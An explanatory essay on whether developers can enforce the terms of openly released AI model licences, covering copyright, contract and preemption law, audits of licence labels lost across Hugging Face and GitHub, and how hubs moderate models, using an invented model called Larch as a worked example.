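Some terms in a copyright licence are covenants rather than conditions, which means the owner can enforce them only under contract law. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a company sold a bot that played World of Warcraft for its users, although the game's terms banned bots. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that breaking a term is infringement only if the breach is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Using a bot had no such connection, so players who used one broke a contract but did not infringe copyright.

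The terms of Larch, the invented model, could fall on both sides of this distinction. A programmer who redistributes Larch without its terms breaks a rule about distribution, as Katzer did, while a user who harasses somebody with Larch breaks a rule about conduct, as the players who used bots did. So even if copyright covered weights, a US court might enforce only the pass-through clause through copyright and leave the harassment ban to contract law. Writing "provided that" in front of the ban may not help, because the Ninth Circuit worried that owners could turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making it a condition.

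### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley begin with authorship. The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated material requires a human to have had "creative control" over a work and to have "actually formed" its traditional elements. The Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the person says what to depict and the machine determines how. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. To give a model a particular political viewpoint, for example, researchers collect texts that express it and train the model until its answers change. They choose the texts, but an automated and partly random process sets the weights.

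In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright requires a human author. The owner of the image in that case had named a machine as its only author, so the court did not decide how much a human must contribute.

Developers can reply that training involves many human choices, such as designing the model's structure, selecting and weighting the data, and writing examples of good answers. The Supreme Court has accepted copyright in photographs since 1884, citing the photographer's choices of pose, costume and lighting, even though photographers don't place each speck of colour. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have some control, including techniques for editing particular behaviours, but say that most of a model's behaviour comes from the automated process. The photograph is still a reasonable analogy, and a court could adopt it, although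 nobody can point to the weights that express a developer's choice of data the way a viewer can point to the pose and lighting in a photograph.

A developer would also have to show that weights are more than a functional tool. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system," or "method of operation" from protection, however it is described. Henderson and Lemley think weights probably fall under this exclusion because they are instructions for converting inputs into outputs.

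Object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs, also consists of instructions for a machine, yet a court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it can infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. This response depends on their first argument, because if a court accepted training choices as authorship, the developer could use *Apple v. Franklin* to answer much of the objection about function too.

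A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. US law protects a compilation only if somebody selected or arranged the contents creatively, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping everything available on the internet qualifies. They think any protection would cover only deliberate, individual filtering decisions. The developer would also have to show that the model is substantially similar to the dataset, which will rarely be true.

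A developer could also write a text, train the model to memorise it, and claim copyright in the copy inside the weights. Anyone who copied the model would also copy the text. Henderson and Lemley call this technically dubious and doubt that developers would make the argument, because authors suing AI companies make it about their own works.

Recent rulings have made the argument riskier for developers. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found that song lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that a model is not an "infringing copy" without proof that it stores one. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* says the two decisions directly contradict each other on weights. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*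 (2026) reports that the Munich court took up the subject again in July 2026, in a case about the music generator Suno.

These cases concerned other people's works inside a model, and none decided whether a developer owns its weights. US law also leaves open whether weights are a copy of a work used to train them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that the Copyright Act does not address this, and suggests that weights could be a copy if someone can reliably reproduce the work from them. A developer that used a memorised text to stop one re-uploader would therefore strengthen the case of every songwriter and novelist whose work its model can reproduce.

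The software that comes with a model is the part most likely to have copyright protection, but users can easily replace it. Even if a developer made the weights incompatible with other programs, Henderson and Lemley expect programmers to work out the format and write compatible software. They think *Google v. Oracle* would protect those programmers, because the Supreme Court held in that case that copying a programming interface was fair use.

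### Where the contract stops

A developer doesn't need to own anything to make a contract, but the other person has to agree to it. Henderson and Lemley describe three kinds of online agreement that the Ninth Circuit distinguished in 2025. A clickwrap agreement, which makes the user click to accept the terms, is enforceable. A browsewrap agreement, which claims to bind anyone who visits a site with terms posted somewhere on it, is not. A page that says signing in means accepting the terms falls in between.

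*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found terms attached to all 86 AI tools it surveyed. It cites an earlier conclusion that every court to consider clickwrap, where users accept terms by clicking, had enforced it. The study covers online tools, not downloadable weights. But the official download pages for Meta's Llama and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models also require a click, so those developers can form a contract with anyone who downloads the files directly from them.

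In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced the licence inside a software box against the buyer, and the decision became a foundation for mass-market licences. But the court noted in the same opinion that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the software in the street. A person who downloads a re-uploaded model may never see the licence, and so is in much the same position.

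This recipient might still form a contract with the developer if the new download page displays the original terms and asks for acceptance. Keeping the text of a restriction with the weights can therefore help make it binding, even without copyright. The display matters because most US courts require reasonable notice, and Chae and colleagues report that courts have been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link. A licence file in the download is weaker evidence of agreement than a click to accept the terms.

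RAIL licences try to bind later recipients through a chain of agreements. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the licensing initiative's own account, says that a recipient of an Open RAIL model may relicense it on other terms as long as the use restrictions still apply. The lawyer Kate Downing has objected that the original licensor may be unable to enforce the restrictions against these later licensees.

Suppose the programmer in the Larch example puts the harassment ban in a new licence for Larch-Support, and a customer then breaks it. The customer's contract is with the programmer, who may not want to sue a customer. Larch's developer wants to sue but has no contract with the customer. It also can't sue the programmer for dropping the ban, because the programmer passed it on.

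The GPL avoids this gap by giving each recipient a licence directly from the original authors, but this works because they own the copyright. Without copyright, a developer could require every later agreement to name it as a third-party beneficiary with the right to sue. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell suggests in *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) that a stronger licence than Open RAIL-M could clearly require people to bind their users and could make later developers enforce the terms.

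Either change would help when intermediaries cooperate, but neither would bind anyone downstream of an intermediary that drops the terms. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* calls this lack of downstream enforceability the core limitation of RAIL licences. This limitation helps explain why the expert group behind that assessment put the duty to do no harm elsewhere in its standard rather than in the licence.

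### Restrictions that follow goods

Property law sometimes binds a later owner who never agreed to the restriction. If someone buys land under a rule against building a factory on it, a court may enforce the rule against the buyer and every later owner. Lawyers call such a restriction a servitude. D'Onfro (2024), in *Contract-wrapped property*, explains that the law has allowed servitudes on land for nearly two centuries but has refused them on movable goods, with few exceptions.

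Companies have tried to use intellectual property to impose similar restrictions on goods. The publisher Bobbs-Merrill printed a notice in a novel saying that no dealer was licensed to sell it for less than a dollar, and that doing so would infringe the copyright. Macy's sold it for 89 cents. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), the Supreme Court held that copyright did not let the publisher use a notice to control later sales by people with whom it had no contract.

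*Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) applied a similar principle to patents. Lexmark sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies refilled empty cartridges, which Impression Products then acquired and resold. The court held that Lexmark had used up its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it. Lexmark might have a contract claim against its own customers, but it had no patent claim against Impression. *The Availability of Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions in the Wake of Impression Products* (2024) describes the buyer's promise as "personal to the promisor" and treats restrictions on later buyers as a different question.

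Both cases involved the resale of a physical object. Someone who passes on a model makes a new copy, and the right to resell a book has never included the right to print another. Software companies used this difference to make restrictions follow a program from user to user. They licensed their programs instead of selling copies, and relied on copyright when a user copied or ran a program outside the licence. Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008) describes how downloaded products came with terms that restricted users beyond what intellectual property law required. *Mobblog on Servitudes* (2008), a response to the article, lists open-source and Creative Commons licences among the examples, along with ordinary commercial ones.

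D'Onfro attributes the growth of these restrictions to how courts interpreted copyright law for software. If copyright does not cover weights, a model developer can't use the same method and would be in a weaker position than Bobbs-Merrill, which at least owned the copyright in its novel.

A court could in theory invent a servitude for weights, but the reasons for caution about land apply here too. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Van Houweling argues that the concerns behind scepticism of land servitudes could also guide how restrictions on goods are treated. One such concern is whether later owners can find out about the restriction. A land buyer can usually check a public register, but someone who downloads Larch-Support under a false MIT label has no comparable place to look. Henderson and Lemley add that courts have generally accepted restrictions that travel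 with software when the terms were attached to a specific thing, and that a model may involve no property a developer could attach them to.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even someone who clicked "accept" may have a defence to a contract claim. State law governs US contracts, but federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress deliberately left that material free to use and contracts could otherwise restrict it again. Copyright law may therefore defeat a developer's contract claim even if the weights have no copyright.

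Henderson and Lemley describe a split between courts over when copyright law overrides a contract. Most ask whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. The court in *ProCD*, whose approach many courts follow, treated the agreement itself as enough to meet that test, so copyright would almost never override a contract.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, looks more closely at what the contract does. Genius, a website that published song lyrics but did not own them, accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law overrode the claim, because Genius was using a contract claim to control copying. The Sixth Circuit has also rejected the *ProCD* approach, and the Ninth may have too.

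Courts can also override a contract that conflicts with the purposes of copyright law. In 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed claims by X Corp. (formerly Twitter) against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. X did not own its users' posts, and Alsup held that its terms would create a "private copyright system", remove the defence of fair use and take material out of the public domain. If other courts adopt this reasoning, it could decide many disputes over model terms.

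Henderson and Lemley apply these approaches to three kinds of AI restriction:

| Term | Courts that follow *ProCD* | The Second Circuit's approach | Alsup's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | May enforce it if the contract is valid | Probably overrides it | Probably overrides it |
| No commercial use | Almost certainly enforce it | Overrides it if the forbidden use is copying unprotected material | May override it; wanting payment doesn't help the developer |
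| No harmful use | Likely to enforce it as a limit on use | Better chance, if the court sees more than a limit on copying | May override it, though public policy favours enforcement |

A ban on competing fares worst because it resembles the exclusive rights that copyright gives an owner. It stops people from reproducing a model's outputs or building on them, although the developer probably doesn't own the outputs. Henderson and Lemley also find it hard to accept from companies that trained on other people's work and defended this as fair use. Antitrust law and the doctrine of copyright misuse add to the risk. In one early misuse case, a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence banned customers from competing for 99 years.

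A ban on impersonation protects privacy and people's right to control their likeness, and a ban on malware protects public safety, rather than the developer's control over copies. Henderson and Lemley compare such bans to a case in which Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers to advertise shirts. Copyright law did not preempt the surfers' claims because the surfers objected to the use of their names and likenesses in advertising, not merely to the reproduction of the photograph. Alsup likewise said that copyright should not override state privacy laws. A court may view a harassment ban similarly, unless the developer is using it to disguise a commercial restriction.

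This argument is persuasive, but it helps only against people who have a contract with the developer. A spammer who downloads a relabelled copy has no such contract, and so doesn't need a preemption defence.

Larch's harassment ban is the term most likely to survive preemption. The requirement that large companies buy a licence has a fair chance in most courts, and a better one if the terms contain a direct promise to pay. The duty to display "Built with Larch" is less likely to survive. Henderson and Lemley list naming requirements among the terms that concern copying, display and derivative products, which copyright law itself covers.

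A negotiated contract should be safer than any of these public terms. Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Klyman notes that developers' custom contracts with cloud companies and other distributors often contain use restrictions. A developer can therefore bind a few large hosts directly, without relying on whoever uploaded the files those hosts use.

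Developers may also hesitate to enforce their public terms in court. A company that scrapes websites to train its models benefits when copyright law overrides those websites' terms. If it sues over its own terms, it must defend the kind of contract that could be used against it, and Henderson and Lemley expect judges to notice the inconsistency.

### Other laws that apply to strangers

Trade secret law can bind people who never signed a contract, and it has become popular with AI companies. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* says this is partly because AI has little other intellectual property protection. It describes suits against competitors and former employees. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights, though, can't claim they are still secret. It might keep its training methods secret, but that would not restrict what people do with the model.

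Anti-hacking law has a similar difficulty. Some scholars argue that removing a model's safeguards could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person does not violate the act by misusing access they already have. Henderson and Lemley consider someone who downloads an image generator, removes its filter and makes intimate pictures of people without their consent. The developer gave this user the whole model, so no part of it was off limits.

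The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but openly published weights usually have no such lock. The Copyright Office also said in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning a model in a way that avoids them, was not circumvention under the act.

A developer might have a stronger claim to rights in the weights outside the United States, although Henderson and Lemley cite work that finds similar obstacles in Canadian and EU copyright law. The EU also has a separate database right, which rewards investment and doesn't require creativity. It protects collections of independent items that people can access individually. A training dataset might qualify, but weights probably wouldn't, because a single weight means nothing without the others. British law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to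 whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating it. A developer could try to use this rule, but weights would still have to be a kind of work that copyright protects, and the government has considered abolishing the rule.

A Chinese case is a more promising precedent. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that a company had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of a model that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, used to turn people into cartoon characters. Douyin didn't need a contract with the copier. But the copier was a rival, and Douyin had not released the model, so the case gives little help to a developer that published its weights and wants to stop an individual from using them to harass people.

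### A, B and C

Suppose A, a US company, releases a model called Larch to anyone who clicks to accept its terms. B clicks, downloads the model and uploads an identical copy elsewhere, labeled as MIT-licensed. C finds B's copy, sees only that label and runs the model at home to write hundreds of abusive messages to a former colleague.

If copyright covers the weights, A has a strong case against both B and C. B had permission to distribute Larch only with its terms, so B's upload infringes. The MIT label gives C no rights, because B doesn't own Larch and can't license it. If C honestly believed the label, that is not a defence to infringement, but it can reduce the damages. A could ask a court to stop C from using Larch at all, without proving that harassment breaks a copyright condition.

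C might reply that A offers its licence to everyone who receives Larch. That argument would give C permission to copy the model, but only by relying on a licence that bans harassment. A could then sue for breach of contract, even if *MDY* prevented a copyright claim over the harassment.

If copyright doesn't cover the weights, A probably has no claim against C. They have no contract, C never saw the terms, and A has no servitude to enforce under the old cases on goods.

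A still has a contract with B, who promised to pass on the terms. But that promise restricts distribution, a right copyright law already governs. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce the promise, while one that follows the Second Circuit might not. The pass-through clause may therefore be easier to override than the harassment ban it is meant to pass on.

Even if A won, it would struggle to show how much money it lost from B's relabelling, because it gave the model away for free. A court could order B to take the copy down, but C would still have the model.

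If B instead keeps the terms and makes C click to accept them, C is bound by the harassment ban, which has a good chance of surviving preemption. A can sue C if the agreement is with A or gives A the right to enforce it; otherwise, only B can.

The former colleague may have a claim against C in every version, because harassment law applies to C with or without a licence.

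## Checking whether the terms survive in derivatives and applications

B relabelled Larch only once, but a real model may be uploaded several times before it reaches an application, and any uploader can change the licence. Researchers compared licence labels across hundreds of thousands of these steps and found a different label on 15% to 24% of derivative models. Licences written for AI almost disappeared from the applications that used the models. These audits don't establish how many of the applications had to keep the licence, or whether anyone used a model in a forbidden way.

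### Following the labels

A model card on Hugging Face begins with a block of metadata. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that this block lets the site display the model's licence and link to its training datasets. One field holds a licence label, such as "apache-2.0", and another names the base model from which the uploader made this one. An auditor can read the model's label, then its base model's label, and so on back to the earliest model.

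Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, traced the origins of one compressed model that was labelled both Apache 2.0 and CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use. The model it came from had the same two labels and was a merge of Mistral's Apache-licensed Mistral-7B-Instruct and a second model. That second model and its training data both had non-commercial licences.

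Both licences therefore probably apply to the compressed model, which would rule out commercial use. But Hugging Face's metadata doesn't distinguish between "obey both licences" and "choose either one". A programmer who read the labels as a choice could pick Apache and unknowingly drop the ban.

Records of a model's origins are often incomplete. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues found that developers named a base model for only 29.6% of 1.9 million models and any training data for only 7.1%. Some of the other models had no base model to name because they were trained from scratch. But Stalnaker and colleagues checked 187 of the most popular models and found eight that were compressed versions of other models, and the developers hadn't named the original in the proper field for any of the eight.

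### How often derivative models change licence

Laufer and colleagues measured their 14.98% rate of licence changes only on pairs of models with a declared relationship. To see which way the changes ran, they put 20 common licences in the order that best fitted the data. About 84% of the changes moved down this list, which begins with Gemma's licence and two of Llama's and ends mostly with copyleft and Creative Commons licences.

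The trend towards looser terms is real but has exceptions. The same list puts MIT before Apache 2.0, and Apache 2.0 before the restrictive OpenRAIL licence. Laufer and colleagues also chose the order to fit the licence changes, so even random changes would have matched it about half the time.

Stalnaker and colleagues found a higher rate in older data. The licence differed in 66,460 of 274,104 pairs, or 24%. They counted missing labels as differences, which probably explains most of the gap:

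| Difference between the original and the derivative | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both had labels, with no licence in common | 36,441 | 13.3% |
| Only the original had a label | 19,435 | 7.1% |
| Only the derivative had a label | 10,548 | 3.8% |

The 13.3% in the first row is close to Laufer and colleagues' figure. Among these replacements, 11,001 pairs went from a non-commercial Creative Commons licence to Apache 2.0, and 7,427 went the other way. Some replacements may not have changed the terms. For example, 1,720 derivatives had the label "llama3" where the original had "other", which some uploaders used for models under the Llama 3 licence.

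### What happens over three steps

A derivative keeps the label about 85% of the time, based on Laufer and colleagues' rate. If three uploaders in a row each had an independent 85% chance of keeping it, the chance that all three would keep the original label would be 0.85³, or about 61%.

Uploaders vary, and this can raise the share of labels that survive. Suppose half of all chains have careful uploaders who always keep the label, while in the other half each uploader keeps it 70% of the time. The average for a single step is still 85%, but 67% of labels survive three steps because the losses are concentrated in the careless chains.

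The 85% is also an average across all licence types. Someone who fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model has little reason to relabel it, so the rate for a restrictive licence such as Gemma's could be much lower.

A later uploader can also restore a lost licence. Stalnaker and colleagues describe a compressed model whose immediate source was labelled "other" although it came from Llama 2. The uploader kept "other", added the Llama 2 licence files and asked Hugging Face how to show two licences. Hugging Face had no official position.

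The last step in a chain is often from a model to an application. If the label survived each of two model-to-model steps 85% of the time, and then survived the step to an application at the 4.2% rate that *Don't Trust the Label* reported for AI licences, about 3% of applications would still have it.

### From models to applications

Applications have no field that names the models they use, so researchers have to search the applications' code. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files containing a model's full name. They analysed the structure of each file for commands that run a model, so that a name in a comment wouldn't count. Finally, they ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licences, on each project's licence and notice files.

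This linked 6,999 models to 136,375 projects. The paper gives the same number of projects before and after the check for working code, so it's unclear how many projects the check removed because they only mentioned a model.

Only 0.4% of the links from a model with an AI-specific licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, led to a project with an AI-specific licence. The researchers also wrote rules for which licences conflict, and these flagged 128,568 of 362,424 links (35.5%). Nearly all of the flagged links went from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, and 84.9% went from an AI-specific licence to a permissive one.

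The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the choice of compatibility rules. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two other sets to the same stage, one from an earlier study and one from the European Commission, they flagged only 1.1% and 3.2% of links. They argue that the older rules, written for ordinary software, don't account for the restrictions in AI licences. They are probably right, but most of the reported conflicts still rest on one research group's reading of those licences.

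The same group's *Don't Trust the Label* followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3% passed through at least one item with no clear licence. Of the chains with a recognised licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications that used it did not carry that type of licence. The study covered only models that declared their training data, so its 4.2% survival rate is not evidence of an improvement on the earlier 0.4%.

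*Don't Trust the Label* contrasts these losses with permissive licences, which survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. But most applications have a permissive licence whatever model they use. The 2025 study gives enough detail to compare the two rates:

| Type of licence on the model | Links where the application had the same type | That type's share of all licences found in applications |
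|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike (a weaker copyleft) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If programmers chose their licences without looking at the model's, about 91% of permissively licensed models would end up in permissively licensed applications. The observed figure is barely higher, so it doesn't show that programmers deliberately preserved the model's terms. Copyleft licences reappear in applications four times as often as chance would suggest. Some programmers may be obeying the licence, while others may prefer copyleft and look for models that use it.

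### Labels without the licence text

A model can carry a licence label without including the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, all licences that require people to pass on the licence text. They counted the text as present if the licence scanner ScanCode matched at least 90% of it, and found that 95.8% of the models lacked it.

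The researchers looked for licences by searching for files with likely names. When they scanned every file in a sample of 364 models, they found that this search had missed all the licences in only 2.2% of them, so the search method explains few of the missing licences. Large companies did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, including Google and Microsoft, only seven had both the full licence text and a copyright notice.

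None of these licences restricts use, so the 95.8% doesn't measure how often usage restrictions disappear. The missing text would matter more for a restrictive licence, because most programmers know roughly what MIT allows, but someone who sees only "openrail" can't tell which uses are banned.

Custom licences are even harder to check, because their label is often just "other" and users can't learn the terms from it. Stalnaker and colleagues looked up 25 popular models with this label and couldn't identify the licence for two of them, even after searching other websites. In a random sample of another 25, ten had blank model cards and two had empty licence files.

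### What a missing label proves

The audits mainly show whether the text of the terms survives, and license labels are only a rough guide even to that, since an uploader typed them or a program filled them in. RedMonk warns that some models trained using Llama carry an Apache label that their makers had no right to apply. A scan would count such a model as Apache-licensed, though the Llama terms may still apply to it.

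An application's own code can lawfully have a different licence from the model, but Jewitt and colleagues note in their 2025 study that AI licences commonly require the application to include the model's original terms. The maker of a shopping assistant could therefore release its code under MIT and put Larch's licence in a separate file. ScanCode would probably find that file if it had an obvious name, but would probably miss the terms if they were in an ordinary help page.

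Many of these projects may not distribute the model at all. Code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name doesn't need to contain the weights, because whoever runs the code can download them from the model's own page, where the original licence still appears.

Whether the pass-through clause applies depends on its wording. Gemma's would cover a company that runs the model and offers access over the web, but whether it covers someone who only publishes code is less clear. The audits don't separate these cases, so 35.5% is better read as the share of links that need checking than as a violation rate.

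*Permissive-Washing* reports that applications kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) from properly documented models to applications. The missing notices are not necessarily license violations, because a project that doesn't copy the model may have no duty to reproduce its notice.

The audits also didn't look at what the applications do. An application could keep the licence and still spy on people. One that uses StarCoder to complete lines of code doesn't break a ban on surveillance, whether or not it carries the label.

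The Llama 3 licence requires the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama 3", which anyone can check. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 473 of 3,335 models labelled with that licence (14.2%) had names beginning with "llama3". If they searched for that exact string, they would have missed names that begin with "Llama-3", so real compliance may be higher. But only about 73% had "llama" anywhere in the name, so many people who kept the licence's label apparently didn't follow one of its simplest instructions.

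### Carelessness and deliberate removal

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and habits of openness outweigh the fear of legal enforcement, which would explain why so many licences became looser. But people choosing familiar licences would produce much the same pattern, because the most familiar ones, Apache and MIT, are permissive, so we can't tell from the labels alone why somebody changed a licence.

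Several details suggest carelessness. The large organisations that left out their own permissive licence texts gained nothing by doing so. Some uploaders label a model Apache but name a Llama model as its base in the same block of metadata, which someone trying to hide its origin would be unlikely to do. When a user asked for a missing licence label (robinsmits, in *Add License Tag*), a member of the company Unsloth replied "Whoops!!" and added an Apache label.

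Software can also lead people to use the wrong label. In the forum post *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?*, a user tried to upload a model with the correct label, "llama3.1", but Hugging Face rejected it because the label wasn't on its list of accepted licences. The user had to choose another label or wait for the list to change.

Limited staff is another likely cause. A respondent in *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024), a study of legal practitioners, thought that most companies care about compliance but that very small ones are "just flying by the seat of their pants".

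Others may leave a licence out because they think it doesn't bind them. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, argue for better compliance but acknowledge this objection. A reminder wouldn't persuade people who hold this view.

The audits probably undercount deliberate removal of licence terms. They can compare two models only if the uploader names the base model, and someone who wanted to escape the original licence could leave it unnamed. The evidence that most changes are careless therefore comes from a sample that excludes anyone who did this.

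### What better tools could fix

The simplest remedy is to copy the label automatically, and some software already does. When a programmer fine-tunes a model with one version of Hugging Face's Transformers library and specifies no licence, the library copies the base model's label into the new model card. Laufer and colleagues found wording about automatic generation in the cards of about 30% of derivative models, so some of the 85% of labels that survived may have been copied without anyone deciding to keep them.

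This default works less well for custom licences. The code copies only the short label, so a model derived from one marked "other" is also marked "other", without the licence's name or a link to its terms. A model card template from the US Department of Energy (2026) handles this better, as it has fields for the base model's address and for a standard licence identifier or, failing that, a name and a link to the licence file.

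Copying licence labels automatically could restore most of the 19,435 that derivatives lacked in Stalnaker and colleagues' data. It would help less with the 36,441 pairs whose licences differ, since somebody may have chosen the new licence. A warning at upload might catch some of those pairs. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub show the earlier licences beside the new one and flag conflicts.

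No existing tool automatically tracks a licence from a dataset on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. Scanners such as Black Duck read the lists of components that ordinary software declares, and these lists usually leave out models. Two standard formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can record the whole chain, but people still have to fill them in.

The 2025 study's prototype, LicenseRec, takes an application and the licences of everything it uses, then searches for a licence compatible with all of them. It found at least one for 86.4% of the flagged links between models and applications. This is encouraging, but it means only that a suitable licence existed. Nobody asked the programmers to adopt it, and LicenseRec relies on the original licence labels being correct. Some conflicts also can't be solved this way. For example, a company that wants to sell an application built on a model licensed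 only for non-commercial use needs a different model.

Better tools can also help only people who want to comply. *Don't Trust the Label* finds that copyleft survives in 39.0% of steps from models to applications, far more often than AI licences do, and credits this partly to decades of software tools. But programmers have also had decades to learn what copyleft requires and to see people enforce it. A scanner can check that a project includes a harassment ban, but it can't decide whether an insulting editorial breaks the ban or stop someone from writing it.

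### Auditing one model

A company that plans to rely on a model can trace its licence by hand:

1. Save a copy of the model card, the licence file and any terms they link to, and note the exact version of the model. Any of these may change later.
2. Find the base model. If the field is blank, look for clues in the model's name, description and configuration files. A merged model has at least two sources, so follow each one.
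3. Repeat this for every earlier model until you reach the original developer's own page.
4. At each step, compare the label with the licence text. Treat "other", "unknown" and a blank field as unanswered questions, not as permission.
5. Wherever the licence changes, check whether the earlier licence allowed it. If it didn't, assume that the earlier restrictions still apply.
6. Check the licences of the declared training datasets, and of any model whose outputs the developer used for training.
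7. For an application, find out whether it includes the weights, downloads them or sends requests to a hosting company. Then read what the original licence requires in that situation.
8. Ask the uploader or the original developer about any gap. If nobody can answer, choose another model or get legal advice before using this one.

For Larch-Support, the second step would lead to Larch's own page and expose the false MIT label, but only if the programmer had named Larch or left some other clue.

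## Getting model hubs and hosting companies to apply the terms

Better labels help only people who want to comply. To enforce its terms against everyone else, a developer needs help from the businesses that distribute and run its model. Hubs can remove uploads, but they have done so mainly to enforce their own rules, often after public criticism or pressure from payment companies. Hosting companies, which can cut off customers, have been more willing to honour a developer's commercial terms, and in 2026 several made agreements with Moonshot AI to sell access to Kimi K3. There is little public sign that they apply any developer's behavioural restrictions to their customers.

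### What a hub can do

A developer can gate a model on Hugging Face, so that visitors must accept the licence and share their contact details before they can download the files. Gorwa and Veale show such a gate on the page for StarCoder, a code-writing model. The developer can see from the contact details who has agreed, but the gate doesn't cover copies that somebody uploads elsewhere.

Hugging Face can also block or delete a model, though it had no detailed policy for doing so when its first big controversy began. In the summer of 2022, the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board. He had already used it to post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the tools for running it in a browser.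 The staff later decided to block access completely.

A year later the company adopted a policy that covers models as well as comments and restricts any content that violates "an applicable License". This gives a developer a remedy that a court might not. Larch's developer could report the copy labelled MIT, and Hugging Face could delete it without deciding whether copyright covers weights, because the uploader had agreed to the hub's rules.

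In August 2023, Hugging Face enforced a usage restriction that had passed from a component to a derivative. It took down a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The model's creator had used a voice-conversion project whose licence banned "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face staff cited that clause.

This isn't an encouraging precedent. The model could produce satire that would be lawful in many countries. Hugging Face at first hid who had requested the removal, then said after press coverage that the request came from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had also applied pressure. Hugging Face removed a second Xi model, named after Winnie-the-Pooh, without publishing any request, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. In 2021, GitHub received a comparable request from Beijing, based on Chinese law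 rather than a licence, and apparently refused to remove the files worldwide.

Enforcing every licence consistently would take a lot of work. Hugging Face has no fixed list of licences it will enforce, so its moderators may have to interpret any restriction a developer invents. A moderator handling a complaint about a stolen photograph mostly needs to know who owns it and what the owner allowed, but to enforce the ban on "political activities", the moderator must decide what counts as political.

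Removal can also be a mistake. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the US recording industry complained. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, then set up a $1 million fund to help other programmers defend themselves. A small hub could not afford to examine many complaints this carefully.

### Removing a model without removing its copies

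GitHub had a clearer reason to act in 2019, when somebody shared DeepNude, software that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it after widespread criticism, but other people had already made copies. GitHub disabled several copies for breaking its acceptable-use policy. Gorwa and Veale still found copycat versions on GitHub in autumn 2023.

Civitai, the hub for image-generation models, began with almost no moderation. Its staff told users they had copied the terms of service from a standard document and that "none of us are lawyers". In mid-2023 it banned sexual or suggestive images of real people. Software scanned uploaded images for mature content, and human moderators reviewed new images from any model marked as representing a real person.

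But Civitai relied on uploaders to mark their own models, and someone who wanted to make abusive images had a reason not to. It also reportedly had fewer than ten employees, while the site received an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month. In April 2024 it introduced a paid storage service called Vault, which let users keep their favourite models even after Civitai had deleted them from the public site.

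*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that people had adapted to imitate a specific person. Most were on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

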